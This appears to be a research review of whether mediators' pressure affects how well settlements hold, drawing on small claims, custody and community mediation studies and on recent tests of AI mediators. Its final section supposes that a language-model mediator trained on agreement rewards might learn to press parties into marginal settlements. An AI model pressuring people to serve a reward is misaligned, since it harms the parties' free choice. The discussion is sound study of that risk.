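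Vidmar uses the term admitted liability for cases in which the defendant concedes part of the claim, and this concession could affect payment as well as outcomes. A landlord who says from the start that he owes $700 of a $1,200 deposit will probably pay an $800 settlement, whoever arranges it. One who says he owes nothing may resist any figure. In Vidmar's sample of 203 disputed cases, 38% of the defendants who admitted part of the claim settled at the mediation hearing, compared with 11% of those who admitted none of it. The settled cases therefore had a higher proportion of defendants who already meant to pay than the unsettled ones.

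McEwen and Maiman (1986) responded in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome* by rearranging Vidmar's figures. The table shows the share of Ontario defendants who paid anything.

| Defendant's position | After mediation | After trial |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted part of the claim | 93% of 30 | 84% of 17 |
| Admitted nothing | 100% of 8 | 48% of 29 |
| Both groups | 95% of 38 | 61% of 46 |

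They conclude that mediation matters regardless of how much liability the defendant admits, and matters most when he admits none. Vidmar's point about admitted liability still explains part of the 34-point gap in payment between mediated and tried cases. If the tried cases had contained the same mix of defendants as the mediated ones, about 76% of tried defendants would have paid something, instead of 61%, so admitted liability would explain about 15 points. The other 19 depend heavily on eight mediated defendants who denied all liability and paid anyway.

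McEwen and Maiman add that the problem should be smaller in Maine, where many cases never reached a mediator for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Vidmar (1987), in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, replied that neither data set could settle the matter, because his own was too small and theirs did not record what defendants had admitted. He withdrew his claim that the type of case matters far more than the procedure in determining whether a dispute ends in compromise, and estimated instead that it matters somewhat more. He was less definite about payment.

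The same reply also draws on 204 mediation hearings and 73 trials that Vidmar and his assistants had watched. In the hearings, the court's referees, acting as mediators, hinted to defendants, sometimes bluntly, that they needed to pay and could face sanctions if they didn't. The judges never discussed payment in the trials. The difference in compliance might therefore come from mediators emphasising the debt "in an authoritative, coercive way", as Vidmar puts it, and owe little to consent.

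If he is right, the Ontario results are evidence that one kind of pressure improves compliance. The referees' warnings gave defendants more to lose by defaulting, much as conditional aid did for the rebels in El Salvador, but did little to make the settlement harder to refuse. Vidmar's 1987 note doesn't compare defendants who heard these warnings with mediated defendants who did not, so it doesn't measure the warnings' effect. The referees also gave the warnings more often to defendants who admitted part of the debt, and those defendants were more likely to pay anyway.

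McEwen and Maiman also drew a new sample from five of the same Maine courts and checked whether defendants paid before or after the plaintiff took further legal action. Among defendants who paid something, 84% of those with mediated settlements did so without further action, compared with 51% after a trial. This suggests that mediated defendants needed less enforcement, contrary to what Kelman's theory predicts for people who were merely pushed into settling. But a defendant who paid because the mediator had warned him about sanctions would also count as paying voluntarily.

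The two courts may have differed in how hard their mediators pushed. McEwen and Maiman describe the Ontario referees as more authoritative, and Vidmar reports that some litigants called the referee "Your Honor". Referees would urge people to split the difference and save themselves a day in court, or call a quarrel between old friends silly. But the Ontario parties often didn't have to answer on the spot. Many asked for a few days to think it over, and over a quarter of the disputed cases settled after the hearing, usually along the lines the referee had suggested. Comparing how often defendants paid when they settled at the hearing and when they settled later would be one way to find out whether people are less likely to pay if they agreed in a hurry.

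### A smaller gap in Boston

Roselle Wissler's *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (1995), which compared 221 cases from four courts in the Boston area, found much less difference between mediation and trial. The mediators were volunteers, many of them students, whom the Harvard Mediation Program had trained to help parties find their own terms. Wissler interviewed litigants six to twelve weeks after court and counted only money paid before the plaintiff took further action.

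| How the case ended | Cases with payment data | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated settlement | 56 | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Trial after failed mediation | 38 | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Trial only | 55 | 60% | 9% | 31% |

Fewer mediated defendants paid nothing, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When everyone who entered mediation is counted, as in the Maine comparison, 66% paid in full, compared with 60% for trial alone.

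The two studies differ mainly in how often defendants paid after trial. At the first interview in Maine, a month or two after court, 73% of mediated defendants and 35% of those who had only a trial had paid in full. In Boston, at a similar point, the figures were 62% and 60%. The Boston figure for trials may be high partly because of who agreed to be interviewed. Wissler reached at least 60% of litigants who had tried mediation, but only 36% of trial-only litigants in two courts and 16% in the other two. Defendants who hadn't paid might well have avoided her call. She answers that plaintiffs who hadn't been paid would have been especially keen to talk, and that defendants whose mediation had failed also paid at a high rate after trial, even though their response rate was high.

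Compliance in Boston was the same whether the defendant had chosen the procedure or the court had imposed it. One of the four courts allowed an unusually clean comparison because it assigned cases almost at random. It required the first few cases on each day's list to try mediation and sent the rest to the judge, and the order of the list depended only on when the plaintiffs had filed. Wissler pools the four courts in her results on payment, so she doesn't report the effect in that court alone.

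She also found no significant link between payment and whether defendants thought the process or outcome was fair, which agrees with Vidmar's Ontario data and conflicts with McEwen and Maiman's. Defendants paid a larger share when they owed less, when they felt more obliged to pay, and when they thought the hearing had been thorough. Admitted liability, which was central to Vidmar's objection, made no significant difference.

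These tests included only about 62 defendants, too few to detect any link that wasn't fairly strong. Defendants who were more satisfied with the process, or felt more control over presenting their side, did pay more. These correlations (0.26 and 0.30) were significant until Wissler corrected for the number of tests she had run. The safest reading is that reported fairness has at most a moderate effect on payment, and that the size of the debt matters at least as much.

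### Compulsory referral beyond small claims

RSI, an American organisation that collects research on court mediation, has summarised a comparison that also covers larger lawsuits. One part covers 37 compulsory and 87 voluntary mediation cases in small claims courts. This is probably the Boston sample again, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence. The other part covers 610 cases in Ohio's common pleas courts, which hear ordinary civil suits, during a "settlement week" set aside for mediation. Both sides had asked to mediate in some cases, only one side had in others, and neither had in the rest.

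Compulsory cases settled less often than voluntary ones, and fewer of the people sent to mediation were satisfied or thought the process fair. They did not report more pressure to settle, however, so being ordered to mediate does not seem, on its own, to have made people feel pushed to sign. The researchers also looked at savings of time and money, but they did not follow the cases to see who kept the agreements.

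England and Wales now use compulsory referral on a much larger scale. In May 2024 the county courts began automatically sending disputed money claims of up to £10,000 to a free one-hour mediation by telephone. The mediator speaks to each side separately, whereas in Maine the defendant made his promise to the plaintiff's face. McEwen and Maiman thought that carrying messages back and forth reduces the parties' part in the settlement, and they attributed payment to embarrassment and to the direct trading of concessions. If they are right, defendants may feel less bound by promises made through a mediator by telephone, and the Maine payment rates would overstate how often defendants pay under the English scheme.

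### Pressure to accept

Researchers have given compulsory attendance a fair test in these courts, although on small samples, but they have hardly tested pressure from the mediator to accept a settlement. McEwen and Maiman noticed that some mediators gave up quickly on a case and others persisted, but they didn't record which mediator handled which settlement in a way that allowed comparison with payment. Nor did they ask litigants how hard the mediator had pushed. The remaining evidence is a few remarks, such as those of one plaintiff who reported settling because "I was worn down" and another who said the mediator had leaned towards the other side.

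Wissler asked litigants who had been through mediation how much pressure they felt to accept a settlement. 72% reported little or none, and 11% reported considerable pressure. People who settled and people who didn't gave similar answers, so remembered pressure did not distinguish the two groups in these courts. She reports no test of whether defendants who felt pressured went on to pay less. Such a test would have been unlikely to detect a difference, since 11% of her 56 mediated settlements is about six cases.

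Payment rates are also a poor measure of pressure on plaintiffs, because a landlord will readily pay a low sum that the mediator pressured the tenant into accepting. In both Maine and Boston, defendants paid more reliably when they owed less, so a mediator who always pressed plaintiffs to accept less would have a high compliance rate.

A proper test would require asking each side separately how much pressure it felt and from whom, then comparing payment on settlements of similar size. It would also need far more than the 114 mediated settlements McEwen and Maiman had. If strong pressure on defendants cut the rate of full payment from 81% to 65%, and one defendant in nine felt such pressure, a researcher would need nearly 700 mediated settlements for a good chance of detecting the drop.

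## Pressing tactics in community, custody and civil mediation

The small claims researchers in Maine and Boston knew who paid, but not what the mediator had done to get the settlement. Learning that requires observing the sessions and taking notes. Researchers in New York State and Maryland did this, and checked months later how the cases had turned out.

### What mediators did and who came back to court

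*What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), written for the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts by Lorig Charkoudian, who also ran a community mediation organisation, examined 116 cases in four Maryland courts. About 70% were contract cases. A judge or clerk suggested mediation on the day of the trial, and both sides accepted. An observer classified what the mediator said, for example as asking the parties for a solution or arguing for the mediator's own. The parties answered questionnaires before and after the session. Twelve months later, the team searched court records to see whether anyone had returned to court to enforce the outcome.

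Charkoudian statistically sorted tactics that tended to occur together into three groups: asking the parties for solutions, reflecting their feelings and interests back to them, and offering the mediator's own opinions and solutions. Many mediators used all three in one session. She also measured the share of the session spent in caucus, meaning private meetings with one side at a time. The table shows what was associated with heavier use of each tactic, after she adjusted for factors such as the parties' attitudes beforehand and whether anyone had called the police.

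| Tactic | Parties felt pressed | Cases settled | Returns to court for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the parties for solutions | Less | More | Fewer |
| Reflecting feelings and interests | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Offering opinions and solutions | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Time in caucus | More | No clear effect | More |

The second column comes from three questions: whether the mediator pressured the parties to agree, controlled the decisions, and kept them off important topics.

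Time in caucus made parties feel more pressed and was associated with more returns to court, but it did not produce more settlements. Extra settlements are the usual argument for pressure, even though some of them may fail. When mediators asked the parties for solutions, the parties felt less pressed, returned to court less often and settled more often.

The estimated effect of caucuses is very large. If a case has a 25% chance of returning to court when the mediator never separates the parties, the model puts that chance at about 52% when a fifth of the session, or about eleven minutes of an average session, is spent in caucus. The margin of error runs from 30% to 72%. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate it, and this model estimated 21 effects from 97 cases, of which perhaps a third returned to court. That is fewer than two returns to court for each effect, while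 statisticians usually want about ten.

Charkoudian's report has 18 models, each with four measures of what the mediator did. Of the 72 results, 15 were significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance alone. This suggests that mediators' tactics had some real effects, but it doesn't show whether the effect of caucuses on returns to court is one of them.

Some of the 97 cases never settled, and when one of those returned to court, the claimant was enforcing a judge's order, not a mediated agreement. Charkoudian controlled for whether a case had settled. Settled cases seemed to return less often, but the difference in her model fell just short of significance. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, which compared mediation and similar procedures with trial in the same state's small claims courts, found that cases settled through those procedures returned less often for enforcement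 within a year.

Mediators may also separate people who are already hard to deal with. Charkoudian replies that she adjusted for the parties' hostility and their attitudes before the session. Those adjustments can't cover every reason a mediator might send one side out of the room, such as a suspicion that a defendant has no money.

Mediators' opinions and suggested solutions, which in this model include predictions of what the judge will do, had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on returns to court. Parties whose mediators offered more of them were less satisfied with the outcome a few months later and less likely to recommend mediation, but the researchers reached only 114 of the 269 participants for the follow-up interview.

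People also report their own compliance generously. On a five-point scale, participants gave themselves an average of 4.59 for following through on the outcome and gave the other side 3.67. In a companion study of custody cases, the scores were 4.73 and 3.36. If researchers ask only the person who owes the money or the visits, they will find that nearly everyone complies. Court records avoid this problem but miss people who gave up on collecting.

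### Does feeling pushed predict failure?

None of the studies covered here, in Maryland, New York or elsewhere, directly shows that parties who felt coerced were more likely to break the settlement or return to court. The link is inferred from the mediator's style or from how fair the parties found the process.

Charkoudian asked participants whether the mediator had pressured them and knew which cases came back, but she didn't test whether reported pressure predicted returns. More time in caucus was associated with both more reported pressure and more returns. This doesn't show that the pressure caused the returns, because caucuses could produce the two separately.

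Cases in which parties feel pressed can return to court more often even if the feeling of pressure has no effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 cases involve long caucuses (private meetings with the mediator), and that parties feel pressed in 20 of those and in 5 of the rest. Half of the cases with long caucuses return to court, whether or not anyone felt pressed, and so do a fifth of the others. Then 44% of the cases with pressed parties return, against 32% of the cases without. Long caucuses might lead to more returns because the parties never hear each other's reasons, or never make promises to each other directly.

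The closest the report comes to a direct test concerns pressure to enter mediation. Before the session, participants said whether they felt pressured to take part. Charkoudian combined their answers with three others, on whether they would prefer a trial, hoped to settle and thought mediation a waste of time. Cases that scored high on the combined measure returned to court somewhat more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and only one of the four questions was about pressure.

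The sessions contained little of the pressure that worries critics. When asked whether the mediator had pressured them, participants gave an average answer of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The observers had codes for opinions, advocacy and legal predictions but none for threats, deadlines or repeating the same advice until somebody gave in, so they would have recorded a warning such as "last chance, the judge leaves at four" under another category.

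### Custody disputes

Pressure in custody mediation has more time to do harm, because the parents have to deal with each other for years. Charkoudian used the same method to study it in the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016). She compared mediators' tactics with one another in three counties, because Maryland judges must send every contested custody case to mediation unless there is abuse, which left no unmediated parents for comparison. She then counted the adversarial motions that parents filed in the twelve months after the custody decision.

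The tactics that predicted adversarial motions were those she calls directing, in which the mediator sets and enforces rules of behaviour, explains one parent's position to the other, gives opinions and argues for one side. Heavier use of these tactics was associated with a greater chance of such a motion and with more of them. Parents were also less likely to feel that the mediator respected them and stayed neutral, and the number of agreements did not increase.

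Only 23 of the 125 records in the follow-up contain an adversarial motion, so a few unusually bitter families could account for much of the result. The causation could also run backwards, because a mediator spends more time enforcing rules when the parents keep interrupting and insulting each other, and such parents are also likely to end up in court again. Charkoudian adjusted for how the parents behaved in the session, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

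Motions are also an imprecise measure of broken agreements. They include contested requests to change an order as well as complaints that a parent disobeyed it, and a judge issued some of the orders after mediation had failed.

Directing tactics overlap only partly with mediator pressure. Arguing for one parent's proposal makes it harder for the other parent to refuse, but a rule against interrupting doesn't. The Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, a short summary of the results, notes that the strategies are groups of tactics, not types of mediator. The finding on directing is therefore weak evidence that pushing parents into terms sends them back to court.

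After twelve months, time in caucus, asking for solutions and offering the mediator's perspective had no significant effect on any long-term measure. The caucus result conflicts with the day-of-trial study, as does the finding that more time in caucus made parents more likely to feel respected by the mediator at the time. More caucusing also left parents more hopeless and less inclined to think they could work with each other. RSI concludes from the two Maryland studies that more caucusing leads to poorer outcomes overall. That fairly summarizes how people felt about the other party, but only one of the two studies found more returns to court.

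Mediators who used the gentlest tactics, mainly reflecting the parents' feelings and interests, got significantly fewer agreements in mediation. But their cases were as likely as others to end in a consent order, the court order that records what parents have agreed, so some of these parents evidently reached agreement later, which a count taken at the end of the session would miss. Six months on, these parents were also more likely to say that they could talk to the other parent and work as a team.

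Kressel and colleagues (1994), in *The Settlement-Orientation vs. the Problem-Solving Style in Custody Mediation*, found a clearer difference between styles in an intensive study of 32 cases. Most of the mediators aimed mainly for an agreement, while others took a problem-solving approach and worked on the causes of the parents' conflict. The problem-solving mediators got more settlements, their settlements lasted longer, and parents thought better of the process. The advantage was greatest when parents were in severe conflict, where defenders of pressure would expect pushing for a deal to work best.

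With only 32 cases, a few families could produce this pattern, and the same researchers identified the styles and judged the results. The study also did not compare soft mediators with forceful ones, since Kressel and colleagues describe the problem-solving style as the more vigorous of the two. A mediator who asks hard questions about who will drive the children on Wednesdays may be pressing the parents quite hard to think through the arrangement without pressing them to sign.

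The Maryland day-of-trial data are a rough check, because Charkoudian also recorded how much importance mediators attached to reaching an agreement. Their answers predicted neither settlement nor returns to court. But mediators' answers on a form are a poor guide to what they do in a session, and the estimates were too imprecise to contradict Kressel and colleagues.

### Fairness among neighbours

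Community mediation deals with disputes over noise, debts, fences and threats, often between people who will keep seeing each other. Under an agreement, someone may have to keep their music down permanently, with no payment date and no bailiff to enforce it, so compliance depends more on willingness than it does in a small claims court.

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, recorded 73 sessions of about 75 minutes each and interviewed the parties immediately afterwards and again four to eight months later. They found no link between their judgments of how well each agreement solved the immediate problem and later compliance, better relations or the absence of new problems. The clarity and feasibility of the agreement didn't predict long-term success either, nor did how far the parties got what they wanted in the session.

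When respondents, the people complained about, thought that the mediation had been fair and that all the problems had come out, complainants later reported more compliance, better relations and fewer new problems. Because the two judgments come from different people, the link can't come from one cheerful person answering both sets of questions favorably.

The respondent is also the most likely target of pressure. *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation* (Pruitt, 1995), a review of ten years of research at the Buffalo centre, describes complainants as more competitive and demanding than respondents. Respondents criticised their own behaviour more and made more remarks that damaged their own position. A hurried mediator will find it easier to get another concession from someone who is already apologising. The 1993 results suggest that if the respondent leaves thinking the process was unfair,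 the complainant will have trouble later.

That last step is an inference, since a respondent can find a mediation unfair without feeling pressured, for instance because the mediator came late or believed the other side. The evidence from small claims defendants is also mixed, since perceived fairness was associated with payment in Maine but not in Boston.

The null result on agreement quality needs the same caution. With 73 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, and the number of cases with both an agreement and a follow-up must have been smaller, so the study could have missed a modest effect of good terms on compliance. Agreements that nothing is owed would also reveal little about whether workable terms matter, because they are clear and feasible by default.

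*Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (Zubek, Pruitt and colleagues, 1992), an earlier paper from the same programme, examines what helps mediators get an agreement in the first place. It also draws on observations of 73 hearings, at two centres in New York State. Short-term success was more likely when mediators showed empathy, structured the discussion and stimulated the parties' thinking, and less likely when the parties were hostile or the dispute was about intangible things such as respect.

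According to Pruitt's review, parties in these New York cases were very hostile about each other in caucus and did little joint problem-solving there. Joint problem-solving was associated with complainants' reports of better relations months later, so this may be one way caucuses weaken a settlement, apart from any pressure the mediator applies in them.

### How few studies follow the settlement

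Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* is a meta-analysis that combines the results of many studies, but it offers little evidence on compliance or long-term satisfaction. Twenty of the studies measured settlement rates, while only five measured compliance as the parties perceived it, and one measured long-term satisfaction. On average, mediation did better than the alternatives in the five compliance studies, by a small but statistically significant margin.

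The analysis also sorts studies by the mediators' technique. None of the five compliance studies looked at evaluative mediation, in which the mediator tells the parties how strong their cases are, so the analysis cannot show whether evaluation reduces compliance. Only one study examined fairness with evaluative mediators, who did slightly worse than the alternative, by a margin that could be due to chance.

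### Experiments that end at the agreement

Experiments avoid the problem that mediators choose their tactics to suit the parties. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Hostile Mediators*, published in *Management Science*, reports five experiments. Negotiators with a hostile mediator were more willing to reach agreement than those with a pleasant one, and they reached agreement more often when they negotiated for real rewards. The proposed explanation is that the mediator becomes a common enemy, which draws the adversaries together. When the mediator was rude to only one negotiator, willingness to agree did not rise.

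The experiments measured willingness to agree and agreements reached, but not whether negotiators kept their deals, so they offer no evidence on durability. If negotiators agree because they unite against a rude mediator, as the explanation suggests, their deal may weaken when she leaves and they lose their common enemy. But remembering that they solved the problem in spite of her might help it last. Hostility makes the room unpleasant without making any particular offer harder to refuse, so the result may not apply to mediators who set deadlines or make threats politely.

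*Cultural Contingencies of Mediation*, an experiment with American and Turkish students, found that pairs who distrusted each other and didn't want to concede reached more efficient deals under a manipulative mediator, while trusting and flexible pairs reached less efficient ones. Efficiency here means Pareto efficiency, which is highest when no other deal would make one side better off without hurting the other. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that people in mild disputes resent attempts to control them.

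If durability followed the same pattern, mediators would do the most harm by pressing the people who need it least. But the pattern may not apply to disputes between neighbors, because the students received 20 dollars and a lottery ticket and did not have to live next door to each other.

Pruitt's review mentions 36 cases from the Buffalo City Court that researchers randomly assigned to different forms of mediation, which shows that field experiments are possible. This literature most needs a large experiment that randomly assigns cases to pressing or non-pressing mediators and follows up a year later, but nobody has run one. An ethics committee might hesitate to approve deliberate bullying, but it would have little reason to object to randomising whether a mediator proposes terms or sets a time limit.

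### Settlements attacked in court

Some parties ask a judge to release them from a mediated agreement because, they say, the mediator coerced them. Coben, who had earlier charged that mediators routinely manipulate people, studied this litigation with Thompson. *Disputing Irony* (Coben and Thompson, 2006) covers 1,223 American court decisions about mediation from 1999 to 2003, nearly half of which concerned the enforcement of a mediated settlement. Parties who wanted to escape a settlement used ordinary contract defences such as fraud, mistake and duress, which judges seldom accepted.

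Duress is hard to prove after a mediation. Courts normally ask whether a wrongful threat left the party with no reasonable alternative, and a party in mediation nearly always had the alternative of going to trial. The defence also fits badly when the pressure came from the mediator, because the other party may have done nothing wrong and courts are reluctant to set aside a contract over a third person's threats.

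In the Florida divorce case *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (2001), the wife alleged that the mediator in a court-ordered mediation had pressured her to sign by threatening to tell the judge that she was to blame if the talks failed. The appeals court accepted that coercion by a third party would not ordinarily undo a contract. But it held that a judge may set aside a settlement from a court-ordered mediation if the mediator's serious misconduct produced it, because the mediator was working for the court.

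These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many settlements were signed for each one that reached a published decision. Debtors who want to delay also have an incentive to claim that they were bullied. Low success rates for duress claims don't show that coercion is rare, since a party can feel cornered without meeting the legal test. Mediation is usually confidential, which can keep out the only evidence of what the mediator said. However, Coben and Thompson found that judges often heard such evidence without objection.

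A failed challenge to a settlement still matters for durability, because the winner has paid a lawyer to enforce an agreement that was supposed to end the dispute. A study that measures only whether settlements survive would count such a case as a success.

### Time to reconsider

In *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2001), law professor Nancy Welsh argued that courts had come to accept a good deal of pressure from mediators as compatible with free choice. She proposed a three-day cooling-off period, which the parties could not waive, before a mediated settlement becomes binding, so that a party who felt pressured could withdraw without having to prove anything to a judge.

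Letting people withdraw from a settlement within a few days of signing would also reduce the mediator's incentive to wear them down, because doing so would achieve much less. Florida has a version of this rule for property insurance claims, where a policyholder has three business days to rescind a mediated settlement unless they have already cashed the insurer's cheque.

A cooling-off period would probably raise the share of settlements that parties keep, partly by removing weak ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 mediations end in a signed agreement and 14 of those agreements later fail, so that 56 hold, or 80%. If a cooling-off period led parties to withdraw from 10 agreements, 7 of which would have failed, 53 of the remaining 60 would hold, or 88%. The rate would be higher, but three fewer agreements would be kept. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to the parties who withdrew,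 who might settle on better terms or might face a trial they can't afford.

One objection to a right to withdraw from a settlement is that people regret good bargains as well as bad ones. A defendant could also sign to learn the other side's lowest figure, then withdraw and bargain from there. Tenants who have taken a morning off work want to leave with something final. A court could answer some of these objections by limiting the right to unrepresented parties, who are the easiest to pressure and the least likely to know what a judge would award.

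Experience elsewhere suggests that delay wouldn't destroy most settlements. In Vidmar's Ontario court, many parties took a few days to think and still settled. In the Maryland custody cases, agreements reached in mediation could also fall through before the consent order, and were more likely to if somebody had called the police before the mediation. None of the mediators' tactics, including directing, made a significant difference to whether agreements fell through. If directing mediators had been pushing parents into terms they hated, more of their agreements should have fallen through, though with 110 cases only a fairly strong effect would have shown up.

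## What tests of AI mediators measure

Researchers can compare forceful mediators with gentler ones much more easily when the mediator is a computer program, because they can change its tactics by rewriting its instructions. The experiment with American and Turkish students used computer mediators in this way. Since 2024, researchers have also tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as mediators.

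Tests of AI mediators have measured the quality of the mediators' messages, the parties' moods, the degree of consensus and the number of agreements. None of the tests covered here checked whether the parties later kept their agreements. These tests come from research papers. A court or online dispute platform that uses AI may hold records of payments and reopened cases that the papers don't use.

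### Tests with people

*Robots in the Middle* (2024) compared language models with human annotators on 50 disputes written by researchers. Both the models and the annotators chose how a mediator should intervene and wrote the mediator's message. In a blind comparison, the models' choice of intervention was rated at least as good as the human one in 62% of cases, and their messages were rated at least as good in 84%. No disputant answered the messages, so the ratings show only how good the messages looked to outsiders.

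In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people online to play the seller of a basketball jersey in a live dispute. The buyer, always a language model, claimed to have received the wrong jersey and wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator and some had none. After each message from a party, one AI model rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and a score above 7 prompted a larger model to write an intervention.

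The parties walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the margin of error on these differences is nearly 20 percentage points, so the AI mediator may have had no effect on agreement.

The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human novices, and it also raised matters of time more often. Hale and Gratch think language models may naturally tend to suggest solutions instead of only helping the parties communicate. In the Maryland day-of-trial study, human mediators who offered more opinions and solutions had about as many cases return to court as others, so suggesting solutions does not necessarily weaken agreements.

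Sellers also sounded less negative after the AI mediator spoke, though this result depends on another language model's ratings of their emotions. Those ratings agreed moderately with human ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

The experimenters paid people to settle, much as a mediator with an aid budget does. A seller could earn up to $3 on top of the basic $3.50, depending on the deal, but got no bonus if either side walked away. The human mediators also earned a bonus only when the parties agreed. Nobody had to carry out the deal to be paid, since there was no jersey to return or real review to delete.

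The scoring also favored agreement by giving both sides zero points for a walk-away. The sellers had rated avoiding a refund as their most important goal, worth 39 points out of 100 on average. A real seller who walks away usually keeps the money, at least until the buyer complains to someone with authority over the seller.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) covers an earlier stage, in which a mediator prepares each party separately. Thirty-eight students spent eight to ten minutes preparing for a simulated quarrel with a roommate over chores, guests and quiet hours, 20 with an AI mediator and 18 with a human one. They then rated their trust in the mediator, confidence and how prepared they felt.

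The researchers also used a language model, with a person checking its work, to find remarks in which the mediator validated what a student had said. A mediator who agrees with each side in private could make both less willing to compromise in the negotiation. The students answered the final survey after the preparatory talk, not after a negotiation, so their answers can't show whether this happened.

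Results also depend on which human mediators the AI is compared with. A speaker at UNCITRAL (2026) argued in March that no study had compared AI with a trained, professional mediator on any task, and that the evidence therefore overstates AI's relative performance. Hale and Gratch used novice human mediators, and accept that AI would have to be compared with trained mediators before it is used in high-stakes professional settings.

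The same slides describe MAIA, an AI tool used by the Singapore International Mediation Centre. It processes the documents the parties upload, writes chronologies, lists where the parties agree and differ, and drafts settlement agreements for their lawyers to revise. These tasks put little pressure on anyone, but they could still affect durability, since a clear draft leaves less to argue about later. The centre could test this by comparing disputes over agreements drafted with and without the tool.

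### Simulated parties

Mediations are usually confidential, and recruiting disputants is expensive, so many recent tests use language models to play the parties as well as the mediator. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, including one in which a drug company and a health plan bargain over a new medicine. Another model estimated each party's position on each topic and scored how closely the parties agreed. The score averages five ratings, only one of which concerns acceptance of the terms. The others cover goals, understanding, tone and ways of deciding, so a mediator could raise the score by making the conversation friendlier.

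Liu and colleagues compared a generic mediator with a "socially intelligent" one, which had instructions to look for misunderstandings, anger and faulty reasoning before it spoke. Among competitive parties, consensus rose by 10.7 percentage points with the socially intelligent mediator and by 6.8 with no mediator. Among parties who tended to avoid difficult topics, it rose by 13.3 points with the socially intelligent mediator and by 17.5 with no mediator.

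Liu and colleagues suggest that a skilled mediator might lower the score by disrupting parties who are already moving towards agreement, or by bringing out disagreements that they were avoiding. They call the second effect "constructive friction" and think it can prepare the way for lasting alignment. This would explain why consensus often fell just after interventions that the judging model had rated highly. But the simulation ends too early to show whether agreements reached after such friction last longer.

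*SoCRATES* (2026) tested eight AI mediators in 600 simulated disputes each and compared every dispute with the same one without a mediator. The best mediator closed 34% of the remaining gap in consensus on average, and the worst closed 16%. The mediators were mostly open models and included only small versions of the leading commercial ones, so stronger systems might do better.

The two mediators that responded fastest when consensus dropped also achieved the smallest gains. The researchers conclude that these two intervened too often, with little effect. Frequent intervention is not the same as pressure, since a mediator can interrupt just to ask a question. But if intervening more often doesn't bring simulated parties closer, the study offers little support for the usual argument that repeated urging gets more agreements. The researchers acknowledge that they don't score satisfaction, fairness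 or trust.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring durability. The researchers ran more than 14,000 simulations of 330 Chinese civil disputes, varying the parties' behaviour, the cause of the dispute and the mediator's access to legal references. At the end, each simulated party accepted the solution, rejected it or was uncertain, and rated its satisfaction. A language model then read the whole dialogue and estimated the "litigation risk", or how likely the dispute was to end up in court.

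The table gives results for disputes in which all parties behaved the same way. Satisfaction and litigation risk run from 0 to 100.

| Parties' behaviour | All parties accepted | Satisfaction | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 19.0 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 | 19.3 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 25.5 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 64.0 |

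Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, nearly always accepted but were less satisfied than collaborating or compromising parties. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", citing Kelman among others, and warn that it may harm the long-term quality of the resolution. Kelman's theory implies that such agreements are especially likely to fail once nobody is watching. Yet the judging model gave these agreements the lowest litigation risk in the table. The rating was based only on the dialogue, which contains little evidence of dissatisfaction that a party hides.

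The risk score also combines disputes that never settled with settlements that might later break down. Competing parties have a high score largely because they rarely settled. A durability score would have to cover only settled disputes.

Chen and colleagues compared the risk estimates with legal experts' ratings of 50 of the cases. Agreement was good (kappa 0.67, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). But the experts were also predicting from the transcripts, and because the disputes were simulated, there were no court outcomes to show who was right. To test the predictions, researchers would need transcripts of real mediations and records of what happened afterward.

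Legal experts also compared 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed from the same disputes. They rated the proposed solutions equally feasible in 18 disputes and preferred the reconstructed solution in the other two. This is some evidence that the simulated mediators didn't propose absurd terms, but the ratings don't show whether a particular debtor has the money.

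### Training a mediator to get agreements

A language model trained with rewards will repeat whatever earns them, so a mediator rewarded for agreements might learn to press people. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train a mediator. They reconstructed the dialogues of 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation and labelled the mediator's strategy at each step. Their program first learned to imitate those strategies, then practised on simulated disputes, where another model judged how complete the mediation was and rewarded the program accordingly.

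| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes resolved | 77% | 91% |
| Average number of turns | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Average shift in the parties' stance | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row shows how far the simulated parties moved along a four-stage scale of willingness to change. Reward training produced 14 more resolved disputes per hundred but hardly changed the parties' attitudes, so some of the additional agreements may be marginal settlements between parties who had not moved much. An average can't show this directly because it includes disputes that would have settled anyway.

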